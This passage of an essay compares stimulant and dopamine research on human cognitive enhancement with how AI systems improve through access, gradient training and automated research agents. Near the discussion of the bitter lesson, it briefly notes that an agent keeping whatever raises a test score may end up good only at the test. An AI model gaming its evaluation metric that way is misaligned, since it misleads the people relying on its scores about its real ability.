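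Mattay, Goldberg and colleagues (2003), in *Catechol O-methyltransferase val158-met genotype and individual variation in the brain response*, gave healthy volunteers amphetamine, which raises dopamine, and scanned their brains during a working memory task. They measured the efficiency of the prefrontal cortex, meaning how little activity it needed for a given performance. Amphetamine improved efficiency in people with the val/val genotype. In people with the met/met genotype, it made no difference when the task was easy or moderately hard, and made things worse when the task was hardest. The inverted-U curve predicts this pattern, but Wardle, Hart and colleagues (2012), in *Does COMT genotype influence the effects of d-amphetamine on executive functioning?*, note that the harm appeared in just six people.

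A later trial gives somewhat better support. Farrell, Tunbridge and colleagues recruited 34 met/met and 33 val/val men and randomly gave each either a placebo or tolcapone, a drug that inhibits COMT. Tolcapone improved working memory in the val/val men and worsened it in the met/met men. These effects are in the expected direction, but their size is uncertain because each of the four groups had only about 17 men.

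However, *Cortical Dopamine Transmission*, a brain-imaging study, found that COMT genotype did not influence how amphetamine affected dopamine transmission in the cortex. The two groups may therefore respond differently to drugs for a reason other than the one the theory gives.

The curve also doesn't apply to everything the prefrontal cortex does. Floresco (2013) reports in *Prefrontal dopamine and behavioral flexibility* that extra stimulation of dopamine receptors does not appear to harm set-shifting, the ability to switch between rules. Researchers can also be too quick to apply the curve. *Paradoxical dopaminergic drug effects in extraversion* describes a dopamine drug that sped up some volunteers and slowed down others, depending on their personality, and warns that people often invoke the inverted U only after seeing such results. With two groups and one dose, almost any pair of opposite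 effects can be made to fit the curve.

The COMT gene may also illustrate the evolutionary argument. If its met version improved thinking with no drawback, it should have displaced the val version, yet both are common. *Imaging oxytocin × dopamine interactions* describes a proposal that met carriers think slightly better while val carriers cope better with stress, which would keep both versions in the population. However, a single gene of this kind explains very little of the difference between people.

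### How much one dose can do for everyone

A simple formula shows why an inverted-U curve limits what a drug can achieve if everyone takes the same dose. Let b be a person's dopamine level and b* the level at which people perform best. Performance is then

P = P0 − k(b − b*)²

where P0 is the best possible performance and k sets how steeply it falls on either side. Suppose the average person is m below the optimum and a dose raises everybody's level by x. For someone whose distance from the optimum is d = b − b*, performance changes by −k(2dx + x²). The average value of d is −m, so the average change is

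k(2mx − x²)

The average gain is greatest at x = m, where it equals km². It falls to zero at x = 2m and is negative at larger doses.

With k = 1 and m = 0.3, a dose of 0.3 gives the largest possible average gain, 0.09. At that dose, a person who starts 0.5 above the optimum moves to 0.8 above it and loses 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39, more than four times the average gain.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on the differences between people. Suppose dopamine levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. A dose of 0.3 helps people who start more than 0.15 below the optimum, about 62% of the population, and harms the other 38%. If doctors could move each person exactly to the optimum, which for some would mean lowering dopamine, the average gain would be 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34, nearly four times the best that a uniform dose can do. In this model most of the available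 improvement comes from knowing how much to change each person's dopamine, so better knowledge of individual brains would be valuable even without a better drug. But nobody would exceed P0, because changing dopamine only moves people along the performance curve and cannot raise its peak.

The formula also suggests why evolution might leave small improvements behind. Because the loss depends on the square of the distance, when the average level is 0.1 from the optimum, the loss is only 0.01, so selection to correct it is very weak. Such small errors may be common, but correcting one gains very little. Larger gains are likely only where the best level for a modern purpose is far from the best level for reproduction in the past. Researchers who follow Bostrom and Sandberg's questions would look for these cases.

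### Small gains do not show that brains are at a maximum

If the evolutionary argument is right, simple interventions should have small average effects and mainly help people who start with low performance. Some drug studies fit this, including one cited by Hills and Hertwig in which modafinil improved performance only among people with lower IQs. Small average effects alone are weak evidence for the argument, because we would also expect them if the brain were too complex to improve or if drugs were too crude to reach the right circuits. Harm to people who start with high performance is stronger evidence, because neither of those explanations would particularly lead us to expect it, but the best evidence of such harm comes from small experiments.

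The argument is also hard to refute, because if a drug works and has no visible drawback, the argument's defenders can always say that the drawback is hidden. They may be right, as with the mice and their sensitivity to pain, but most users could reasonably ignore a drawback that nobody can find after long use.

The rise in IQ scores over the past century is a better test, because it happened too quickly for genetic change to explain it. Asked about this for the Scientific American article *Ritalin and Other Cognitive-Enhancing Drugs Probably Won't Make You Smarter*, Hills replied that the gains were mainly in the lower half of the population and that smarter people did not seem to be getting smarter. If so, better conditions may have brought more people to a level others had already reached. But Jonathan Wai and Martha Putallaz reported in 2011 that scores had also risen among the top 5%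 of American pupils, at least in mathematics, so Hills's reply is incomplete.

The argument doesn't show that human intelligence is the best any brain could achieve. Human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, so there was plenty of room for improvement for most of that time. Natural selection may have stopped at the present size because larger heads would have made birth more difficult and larger brains would have needed more food when it was scarce. People also inherit different levels of intelligence, and the more intelligent have no obvious disadvantages as a result. The argument gives good reason to expect little from a pill that raises one chemical throughout the brain. It gives much less reason to doubt that a large, coordinated set of changes could work, though this would also require the most understanding.

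### From natural selection to training

If neuroscience has enhanced people so little mainly because evolution left few easy improvements to find, the analogy with the brain is much weaker evidence about AI self-improvement. Partial knowledge of a system might be more useful if the system still had easy improvements left.

Like natural selection, training repeatedly favours changes that improve a score. In a thoroughly trained network, each weight is close to its best value given the others, so a small change to one weight will usually bring little improvement on the task the network was trained for. The formula for dopamine applies here too, with m close to zero. Yudkowsky's warning about parts that evolved together also applies. He contrasted the human brain with a cleanly designed, modular AI that could upgrade itself repeatedly, but training adjusts all the weights in today's networks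 together and does not produce clean modules.

The physical limits on brains apply much less to AI. Larger networks need more chips and electricity, and they also bring diminishing returns, but childbirth and food shortages don't limit their size. Developers can also abandon a design and start again, which no species can do.

Networks may also be far from optimal at what people want, because a training score can differ from a human purpose just as reproductive fitness does. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and was trained to predict text rather than to answer questions helpfully. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a version with only 1.3 billion weights, further trained on human examples and ratings, to those of the original. This was a large and fairly cheap improvement, as Bostrom and Sandberg's test would lead one to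 expect, and OpenAI made it without working out what the weights were doing.

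## The views that access or trial and error matters more than understanding

OpenAI could make that improvement because it could copy a trained network, train the copy further and ask people which version gave better answers. Nobody can do this with a person. Some writers think this lack of access, more than a lack of knowledge, explains why neuroscience has enhanced people so little. Others think intelligent systems improve mostly through search, selection and scale (more computing power and data), and that understanding comes later, if at all. Both views weaken the brain analogy. If access is the main obstacle, the same amount of knowledge could produce much more improvement in a network than in a brain. If improvement comes mostly from search, AI can improve quickly whether or not interpretability succeeds.

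### What researchers can do to a network but not to a brain

Developers can read, change and restore a network's weights, and run as many copies of it as their computers can handle. Brain researchers can do almost none of this. The MICrONS team had to slice up a mouse's brain to map its wiring. In living people, scanners can't show single neurons, and the electrodes that can record them require surgery and reach only a tiny fraction. Changing a brain precisely is harder still. A pill spreads through the whole brain rather than going to one circuit, and if a change does lasting harm, nobody can restore the earlier version.

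*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists what a mind running on a computer could do that a human mind cannot. It could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, try a different change on each, test the copies for a long time and delete those whose changes did harm or made no difference. It could save a snapshot of itself in a good state and return to it later. Once one copy had learned a skill, others might be able to copy it directly, whereas a human child needs two or three decades of upbringing before doing productive work.

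Sotala applies this to uploads too, which are human minds copied into software. They make a useful thought experiment because an upload would be as complex as the original brain and just as much a product of natural selection, but easier to access. An upload could look for improvements by altering its simulated neurons to imitate a drug or an operation, seeing what happened and undoing the change. Nobody has made an upload, so we don't know how well this would work. Deleting thousands of failed copies of a person would also be at least as troubling as most experiments on living people.

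In his reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy cites Sotala's list, including the point that programmers can modify source code quickly, unlike DNA. He also says that some gains from access don't count as recursive self-improvement. A system that buys more memory performs better, but it doesn't get better at improving itself. To do that, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory.

Both papers describe software that is easier to read than today's networks. Sotala expected that programmers could build an AI to be easy to understand and modify, perhaps with design documents it could read. The training program for a modern network is readable source code, but the weights it produces come with no comments or documentation. Today's networks can be copied, backed up and tested in large numbers, as Sotala described, but they are not easy to understand. They are therefore a fairly good test of what access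 can do without much understanding.

### A drug trial and a training run

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States first submits animal data and a study plan, and regulators have 30 days to review them. The trials then go through three phases, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research from the US Food and Drug Administration:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
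|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

If "several months" means six, the three phases together last between two and six and a half years. Of 100 drugs that enter Phase 1, about 70 reach Phase 2, 23 reach Phase 3 and six or seven get past it. The Merck Manual, a medical reference work, says the whole process from early development to approval may take up to 10 years.

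This process is poorly suited to testing enhancement. Phase 1 trials often enrol healthy people, but mainly to find out what dose they can tolerate. Phases 2 and 3 enrol people with the disease, so a drug can pass all three phases without anyone checking whether it improves a healthy person's thinking. Regulators can also halt a trial that exposes participants to unreasonable risk, and healthy volunteers have no illness that would justify a serious risk. University researchers can test an existing drug on healthy volunteers in months, and these studies are a fairer comparison with AI research, but researchers can try only a few drugs and doses this way.

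Human trials also need a lot of people because people differ so much. To have an 80% chance of detecting an SMD of 0.2 at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers need about 390 people in each of two groups. They need fewer if every volunteer takes both the drug and the placebo, but then practice on the first test may affect scores on the second. AI researchers can test a network and a copy with one change on the same questions, so they don't have to average out differences between individuals. If they train each version from scratch, some randomness remains, but they can measure it by repeating the training.

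Changing and testing a network can take minutes. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) describes autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that automates this process. An AI agent, meaning a model that can run programs and act on the results, changes some training code, trains a network for a fixed time and tests it. The agent then keeps or discards the change, records the outcome and starts again, running overnight unattended. At five minutes a run, one computer would complete 96 experiments in eight hours, and about 420,000 in the time the longest Phase 3 trials take.

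That comparison overstates AI's advantage, because only small networks train in five minutes. Training a leading model takes weeks or months and a lot of money. Developers therefore test changes on small networks and hope they will also work on large ones, much as drug companies hope that results in mice will carry over to people.

Extra copies also bring diminishing returns. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which says that n processors speed up a job by a factor of

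1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n)

where f is the share of the job that can run in parallel. If 90% of a research project can run in parallel, a thousand machines make it only 9.9 times as fast, because the other 10% takes as long as before. Experiments that depend on the results of earlier ones belong to that 10%.

### Whether access without understanding is only blind search

Sotala concedes that a mind must understand its own architecture well enough to know which changes are sensible. He cites Richard Loosemore's argument that a mind's overall behaviour may not be derivable from the behaviour of its parts. If so, Sotala says, self-improvement would be slower and would have to rely on systematically exploring similar designs.

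A critic could go further and say that access without understanding allows only blind search, which would be hopeless. A network with a billion weights has about 500 million billion pairs of weights. Testing each pair once, at a million pairs a second, would take nearly 16,000 years.

Training avoids this problem because researchers with full access to a network can calculate which way to change each weight. If E is the network's error and w is one of its weights, the basic rule is

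new w = old w − η × dE/dw

where dE/dw is the rate at which the error rises as w rises, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose E = (w − 3)² and w starts at 1. The error is 4 and its slope is −4. With η = 0.1, the weight moves to 1.4 and the error falls to 2.56. Nobody has to know what the weight does.

Measuring these slopes by nudging a billion weights one at a time would take a billion test runs. The standard method, backpropagation, calculates all of them with about as much computation as three runs. Doing the same for a brain would mean working out how a person's test score depends on each of roughly 100 trillion synapses, which nobody can do. Full access therefore allows a third approach, between blind search and understanding, and most of the abilities of modern AI come from it.

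The objection is stronger for the design of a network or its training program, where developers usually have no slope to follow and have to guess and test. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) examined public logs of agents that were improving machine-learning code by guessing and testing. In the first two rounds 70% of the changes helped, but from the sixth round on only 43% did. Ji and Ding then had agents propose several ideas, compare them with similar past attempts and run only the most promising. Across 4,000 training runs, this gave better final results on a small language model, image classification and forecasting than the same number of runs without it.

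This is evidence that knowledge makes search more efficient. It also suggests that the agents were not searching blindly to begin with, since random changes to working code would rarely help. But their knowledge was about which changes tend to work, and that doesn't require knowing how a network computes its answers.

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) similarly reports that its agents improved three public training recipes without human intervention during the search, partly by applying known techniques. In one run, an agent worked out that the software behind one of the network's main operations was slowing training. Understanding this part of the system was useful without a theory of the whole, though the agent understood the engineering rather than what the weights had learned.

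### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for search and scale is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. He finds the same pattern repeatedly in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a more general method that uses far more computing power overtakes their program. He thinks this happens because researchers plan as if the computing power available to them will stay the same, even though computing keeps getting cheaper.

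In the 1970s, for example, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical models that relied less on knowledge of speech and more on computation, and these won. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to base programs on how people understand the game.

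Go followed about 20 years later. Yudkowsky describes its last stage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). The program AlphaGo began by learning from a large collection of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had a simpler design and used no human games, and it surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself.

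Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should build in only methods that let a system discover things for itself. Sharkey and colleagues likewise hold that developers need not understand the mechanisms behind a network's capabilities, though they still count better training among the goals of interpretability. They admit that the field is far from meeting most of those goals.

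Sutton's examples are about people's knowledge of chess, speech or vision, and of how they themselves think. The brain analogy is about knowledge of what happens inside a system that already works. This second kind of knowledge could be a good guide to designing the next system even if the first kind is not worth building into a program. Sutton's essay gives little evidence about whether it is.

People also supply more of the design than the essay might suggest. Sutton says that modern vision networks use only convolution and some kinds of invariance. Convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so a network that learns to recognise a cat in one corner can recognise it in another. Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied in *A Better Lesson* that people had designed this feature so that networks would not have to learn it, which would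 take far more computation. Early networks of this type were inspired by the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who in the late 1950s and 1960s found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges in particular places. So a partial understanding of brains has helped to improve AI, even though it has done little for human vision.

The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scaling up has kept beating other approaches, but asks for which problems this holds and what researchers should do when the returns diminish. Search needs a score that is quick to measure and hard to cheat. The game of Go has one because a program either wins or loses, but there is no such score for general intelligence. An agent that keeps whatever raises a test score may end up with a system that is good only at the test.

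The view that trial and error matters more than understanding fits much of the human record. Natural selection produced the brain without any understanding, and farmers bred better wheat and cattle for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was. A chemist discovered amphetamine's effects while looking for an asthma drug, long before anyone knew how it acted on dopamine. Selection among people is slow because a generation takes about 25 years, and breeding people like cattle would be monstrous. The closest alternative that some parents might accept is embryo selection, which relies on genetic differences that predict test scores without explaining them.

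But the search view doesn't account for how much unplanned trial and error has already happened. People have been eating, drinking and smoking plants for millennia, and modern patients take thousands of different drugs. If one of these raised IQ by 15 points, someone would probably have noticed. All this trial and error has produced only caffeine, nicotine and a few other stimulants. Either swallowing chemicals is too crude a way to change a brain, as the access view holds, or evolution left few gains that one chemical could provide.

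### When theory transformed a craft

In other cases, trial and error alone would probably have taken far longer. Yudkowsky's example in the MIRI reply is the air conditioner, which depends on the relation between a gas's pressure and its temperature. Someone from 1517 who saw the design would not recognise it as a way to cool a house. They could have tinkered with fans and wet cloths for a long time without inventing a compressor.

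Sotala's figures on planning software support the same conclusion. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving a standard production-planning problem, so a calculation that would have taken 82 years took about a minute. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. The people who wrote those algorithms had a good understanding of the mathematics, and that understanding produced a larger speedup than the cheaper computing power that Sutton emphasises. However, they understood the problem they were solving, which is different from understanding the inside of a trained network.

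Theory and search can also work together. In the early 1900s Fritz Haber wanted to make ammonia, the basis of most fertiliser, from nitrogen and hydrogen. Chemists knew from thermodynamics that high pressure would help, but not which catalyst would make the reaction fast enough. The company BASF tested more than 2,000 substances to find a cheap catalyst, and chemists worked out in detail how it functions only decades later. Their partial theory was valuable because they could use it to decide where to search.

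In 2017, Yudkowsky also compared how much thinking and running experiments matter in AI research. He guessed that processors a thousand times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of five at most, while researchers who thought a thousand times as fast might speed it up by a factor of 50, even though they would still have to wait for experiments. That was before larger training runs produced much of the progress in language models. But if he is roughly right about researchers, AI systems that think quickly could speed up research a great deal without any special insight into their own weights.

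### What each explanation predicts

All four explanations account for the small gains so far, so evidence is most useful where their predictions differ. The access view predicts most clearly that methods that reach brain circuits directly will work better than pills. It also predicts that knowledge of a network's internals will be useful, because researchers can act on what they learn. The complexity and search views both predict that people found most enhancers by accident, so evidence of this would not decide between them.

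| | The brain is too complex | Evolution left few cheap improvements | The brain is hard to reach and edit | Trial and selection do most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who or what found the interventions that work?** | Mostly chance, because theory can't yet predict what will help | No clear prediction about who, but they should work mainly where modern needs differ from ancestral ones | Researchers whose methods happened to reach the brain safely | Mostly chance and repeated testing, with explanations coming later |
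| **Does molecular knowledge yield drugs?** | Rarely, because changing one molecule has unpredictable effects | Yes, but with small gains or hidden costs in healthy people | Only when a drug can reach the right cells and spare the others | Less often than testing many compounds does |
| **Does more direct access to circuits bring larger gains?** | No, unless researchers also know what to change | Not much, because simple changes still have costs | Yes | Only if it allows many more trials |
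| **Does human intelligence have room to rise?** | Possibly, but nobody knows how to raise it | Little through simple changes, more through many coordinated ones | Yes, with better tools | Yes, given enough rounds of selection |
| **Does internal knowledge help to improve artificial networks?** | Little until it is nearly complete | Little on tasks they have trained on thoroughly, more on others | Yes, and more than in brains | Little compared with more training and testing |

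## What stimulants do for healthy people

Healthy people who take prescription drugs to think better mostly take amphetamine, methylphenidate or modafinil. Chemists made the molecules, other people noticed that they were stimulants, and pharmacologists later worked out how they act on dopamine and noradrenaline. Neuroscientists did not design any of these drugs from a theory of how the brain thinks. The drugs raise some test scores slightly, though perhaps more by making people alert and willing to work than by making them better at thinking.

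### How people found the drugs

Lazar Edeleano made amphetamine in Berlin in 1887 for his doctoral thesis in chemistry. According to *Effects of congeners of amphetamine on the human heart*, he did it purely out of curiosity about the chemistry and ran no biological tests. Some forty years later, Americans wanted a cheap substitute for ephedrine, an asthma drug they imported from China. The chemist Gordon Alles made amphetamine again and was the first to describe its stimulant effects, according to *Psychostimulants and Movement Disorders*. Its use for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) began by accident in 1937, when the physician Charles Bradley gave it to children with severe behavioural problems to treat headaches caused by his spinal taps. *Historical development of ADHD from 1753 to 2026* reports that their behaviour improved markedly.

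Leandro Panizzon, a chemist at the Swiss company CIBA, made methylphenidate in 1944. INHN's *Methylphenidate*, a short history of the drug, says ten years passed before anyone reported that it was a stimulant. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Ritalin for ADHD Treatment* includes a story that Panizzon made it to help his wife Marguerite at tennis and named it Ritalin after her nickname, Rita. If the story is true, one of the drug's first users was healthy, though it improved her game by giving her more energy.

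Modafinil comes closest to being a product of brain research. *Modafinil* (Billiard and Broughton, 2018) traces the drug to 1974, when the French company Lafon found that a new molecule, adrafinil, made mice more active. The sleep researcher Michel Jouvet tried adrafinil on patients with narcolepsy, with inconsistent results. Studies then showed that the body converts adrafinil into another active substance, modafinil. In 1983 Jouvet and a colleague found that modafinil kept most of their patients awake. Lafon wasn't interested in selling it until Jouvet insisted. Jouvet used his knowledge of sleep disorders to choose which patients to treat, but Lafon had found the original molecule by observing mice.

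The explanation of how modafinil works came later still. In 1990, *Central α1-adrenergic stimulation in relation to the behaviour stimulating effect of modafinil*, by Duteil, Rambert and colleagues at Lafon, linked the drug's effect to a receptor for noradrenaline. But researchers now think it works mainly by blocking the protein that removes dopamine from the synapse. The best evidence is that modafinil doesn't wake mice bred without that protein, as *Functional neuroanatomy of dopaminergic arousal systems* reports.

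Nobody could have designed amphetamine or methylphenidate from such knowledge, because it didn't exist yet. In the late 1950s, Julius Axelrod discovered the protein that removes noradrenaline, as *Vesicular monoamine transporter (VMAT) regional expression and roles in pathological conditions* describes. Around the same time, Arvid Carlsson found evidence that dopamine is a neurotransmitter in its own right. The drugs have probably contributed more to neuroscience than it did to their development. Research on methylphenidate, for instance, helped to show how important dopamine is to memory and attention, according to *Classics in Chemical Neuroscience*.

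### What they do at the synapse

A neuron that uses dopamine stores it in small sacs called vesicles, some of which empty into the synapse when the neuron fires. Proteins called transporters then pull the dopamine back into the neuron, where a different transporter pumps it into vesicles again. Noradrenaline goes through the same cycle.

Methylphenidate reduces the reabsorption of dopamine and, to a lesser extent, noradrenaline by blocking their transporters. Neurons still have to fire to release these chemicals, so the drug mainly amplifies signals the brain is already sending.

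Amphetamine interferes with the cycle at several points. *The Mechanistic Classification of Addictive Drugs* and *Mechanisms of amphetamine action illuminated through optical monitoring of dopamine synaptic vesicles*, which describes experiments on fruit flies and rodents, together give roughly this sequence:

1. The dopamine transporter carries amphetamine into the neuron.
2. The vesicles' own transporter carries it into the vesicles.
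3. The vesicles become less acidic and leak dopamine, because they need the acidity to hold it.
4. Dopamine builds up inside the neuron, and the outer transporters run backwards and push it into the synapse.

This release doesn't depend on the neuron firing, so amphetamine partly replaces the brain's own signal instead of amplifying it.

Modafinil blocks the dopamine transporter, as methylphenidate does, but it also changes the levels of other neurotransmitters. Caffeine instead blocks receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up while people are awake and makes them sleepy.

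Even at this level it is hard to say which neurotransmitter is responsible for what. *Modafinil as a Catecholaminergic Agent* points out that the noradrenaline transporter binds dopamine more tightly than noradrenaline, at least in genetically engineered cells, so a drug that blocks the transporter may raise levels of both. This account also explains only why there is more dopamine at the synapse, not why that should help someone remember a list or solve a puzzle.

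### Small gains on laboratory tests

The largest recent summary of the evidence, *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020), pooled 47 studies that compared one of the three drugs with a placebo in healthy adults who had slept normally. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (Kredlow and colleagues, 2019) pooled 19 trials of single doses of modafinil, some of them on psychiatric patients. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (Ilieva, Hook and Farah, 2015) pooled 48 studies of amphetamine and methylphenidate, with 1,409 participants in total.

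| Drug | Analysis | Overall SMD | Effects on particular abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | Roberts and colleagues | 0.21 | Recall 0.43, sustained attention 0.42, inhibitory control (holding back a response) 0.27 |
| Modafinil | Roberts and colleagues | 0.12 | Memory updating (replacing old items in mind with new ones) 0.28 |
| Modafinil | Kredlow and colleagues | 0.10 | No significant difference between abilities |
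| Amphetamine | Roberts and colleagues | No significant effect | None |
| Amphetamine and methylphenidate | Ilieva and colleagues | Not given | Small for inhibitory control and short-term memory for events, medium for memory after a delay, small and uncertain for working memory |

Methylphenidate raises healthy people's test scores by about three points overall on an IQ-like scale, and modafinil by less than two, though the tests mostly measure narrow skills.

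Some of the larger figures may be flukes. Roberts and colleagues looked at up to 24 combinations of three drugs and eight abilities, and about one of these would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. The results for recall and sustained attention are too strong to dismiss as flukes. The result for modafinil and memory updating could be one, and Kredlow and colleagues found no sign that modafinil helps one ability more than another.

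Publication bias, the tendency to publish studies that find an effect and not those that don't, is a more serious problem. The studies that Ilieva and colleagues analyzed averaged only 29 participants. If each person takes both the drug and a placebo, and their two scores correlate at 0.5, a study of that size reaches significance only if it measures an SMD of about 0.38 or more. If the true effect is 0.2, a study that finds a significant benefit therefore overstates it by a factor of about 1.9 or more. Ilieva and colleagues found evidence of publication bias for working memory and for memory after a delay, which showed the largest effect. They concluded that the drugs' benefits are probably modest overall.

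The trials also differ from how people use the drugs. In most of them, well-rested volunteers take one dose and do short tests in a laboratory. A student might take the drug for weeks before an exam, while sleeping badly, to get through many hours of reading. Roberts and colleagues note this mismatch. The trials could miss a benefit, since stimulants help tired people more, or a harm, since a pill that keeps someone working late also makes them sleep less.

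### Three drugs and a mock exam

Drugs are hard to compare across trials because each trial uses its own tests. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, gave the same tests to 48 healthy men in three groups of 16. Each man took a placebo on one day and his group's drug on another: 20 mg of methylphenidate, 200 mg of modafinil or 200 mg of caffeine (about two cups of coffee).

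Methylphenidate helped the men remember words. A day after studying a list of 72, they recalled 20.7 on average, compared with 14.1 after the placebo. They also felt less tired. Caffeine shortened their reaction times in a dull vigilance test. Modafinil had no significant effect on anything. None of the drugs significantly improved working memory, logical reasoning or processing speed, and none significantly harmed another ability. But Repantis and colleagues call the trial a pilot study, and with 16 men per drug, it could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

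*Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025) reports an experiment in which 75 students studied four short texts for 35 minutes, on subjects such as Norse settlements and naval warfare, and took an exam on them the next day. One group took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebos. The groups averaged 39.4, 40.9 and 37.8 out of 72 points, respectively, and the differences were not significant.

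The title of their paper overstates these results. The group that took the drug before the exam scored 3.1 points higher than the placebo group, a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations, which is more than methylphenidate's average effect in the meta-analysis. With about 25 students per group, the trial was likely to detect an effect only if it was large, around 0.8 standard deviations. A Bayesian analysis in the paper favours no effect, but a modest one remains possible. The trial does make it unlikely that methylphenidate turns a weak student into a strong one.

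### Working harder on the knapsack problem

Most laboratory tests are too simple to show how a drug affects someone working on a hard problem. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used the knapsack problem, in which a person chooses from items of different weights and values to get the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit.

The obvious method, adding the item with the most value per kilogram each time, can miss the best combination. Suppose the limit is 10 kg. Item A weighs 6 kg and is worth 9, while B and C each weigh 5 kg and are worth 7. A has the most value per kilogram, but it leaves no room for B or C, so the total is 9. Taking B and C instead gives 14. With 12 items there are 4,096 possible combinations, so people need a systematic way of searching.

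Bowman and her colleagues recruited 40 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 35. Each came to four sessions at least a week apart and took a different capsule each time, in an order that varied between people: 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine (the more active form of amphetamine), 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which. Ninety minutes after taking the capsule, the volunteers tried eight knapsack problems twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt. The screen showed the total weight and value, so they didn't have to do arithmetic or remember the totals.

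Volunteers found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs didn't significantly change this. The value they packed fell slightly on the drugs, by a statistically significant but tiny amount. But they worked noticeably harder:

| Change from placebo, per attempt | Methylphenidate | Dextroamphetamine | Modafinil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time | 29 seconds | 19 seconds | 9 seconds (not significant) |
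| Extra moves (adding or removing an item) | 6.1 | 7.2 | 1.9 (not significant) |
| Value gained per move | Lower | Lower | Lower |

On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they spent on the hardest ones after a placebo.

The fall in value per move, which Bowman and colleagues call productivity, is partly due to people making more moves. Someone who reaches 90% of the best value in 18 moves gains 5% per move, while someone who needs 24 moves gains 3.75%. Anyone who makes more moves without a better result scores lower on this measure, even if their thinking hasn't got worse. The first full knapsack that people put together, before they began swapping items, is better evidence of how well they were thinking. On the drugs, it had fewer items in common with the best solution. Bowman and colleagues conclude that people were searching more randomly.

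The drugs also seemed to reverse the volunteers' ranking. People with above-average productivity on the placebo tended to be below average on each drug, and vice versa. Luck on the placebo day can't explain this by itself, because it would weaken the correlation between the two sets of scores but not make it negative. The reversal seems to support the inverted-U curve, but if it came from each person's dopamine level, both drugs should have helped the same people, since they raise the same neurotransmitters. Instead, people who did relatively well on dextroamphetamine tended to do relatively badly on methylphenidate.

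There are other reasons for caution. Bowman and colleagues made no predictions beforehand and chose their statistical models by how well they fitted the data, so another group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the details. The doses were at the high end of what doctors prescribe. Andrew Westbrook, a researcher at Brown University, warned in MDedge's *Cognition-boosting ‘smart drugs’ not so smart for healthy people* (2022) that the effect may depend on the task. He suspects that extra dopamine makes people mentally impulsive, which is a handicap when they have to override an obvious response. The knapsack problem could be such a task, because the obvious first item may be the wrong one.

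The volunteers also took four standard tests of reaction time, planning, spatial working memory and self-control. How a drug affected someone on those tests didn't predict how it affected them on the knapsack problem. The meta-analyses mostly pool simple tests like these, so their figures may be a poor guide to what a stimulant does for a programmer or an engineer.

### A revised account after nearly ninety years

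Bradley thought that amphetamine improved children's behaviour by strengthening the brain areas that control attention. Later researchers located this effect in the prefrontal cortex, and many doctors learned it as fact. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, December 2025) presents evidence against this explanation.

The brain scans came from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, which follows 11,875 American children and scanned them at ages 8 to 11. Complete and usable data were available for 5,795 of the children, 337 of whom had taken a stimulant on the morning of their scan. The scans measured functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together while a person lies still.

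Brain connectivity in the children who had taken a stimulant differed most in regions for movement and hearing. Connectivity within these regions was lower, as it normally is when people are alert rather than asleep. In these children, movement regions were also more strongly connected to networks that help people judge how rewarding a task will be. Kay and colleagues found no significant differences in the networks for attention. The pattern didn't appear in children who had a prescription but had skipped their pill that morning, or in children who had taken a common allergy drug.

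Brain connectivity in children on stimulants resembled that of children who slept longer. Among children who hadn't taken a stimulant, connectivity differed between those who slept less and those who slept more, but among children on stimulants it didn't. Short sleepers on stimulants got better grades than other short sleepers, and about the same grades as well-rested children who took nothing. Children with ADHD also did better on stimulants. Among children who slept enough and didn't have ADHD, those on stimulants reacted about a tenth of a second faster in a memory task, but their grades and test scores were no better.

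The researchers hadn't decided which children took stimulants, so they checked the result in five healthy adults. They scanned each adult for two to three hours without the drug and for 15 to 60 minutes on 40 mg of methylphenidate. Connectivity again weakened within the movement regions and strengthened between them and the reward-related networks. Nico Dosenbach, the senior researcher, says in WashU's *Stimulant ADHD medications work differently than thought* that stimulants "pre-reward our brains", so people keep doing things they would normally find dull.

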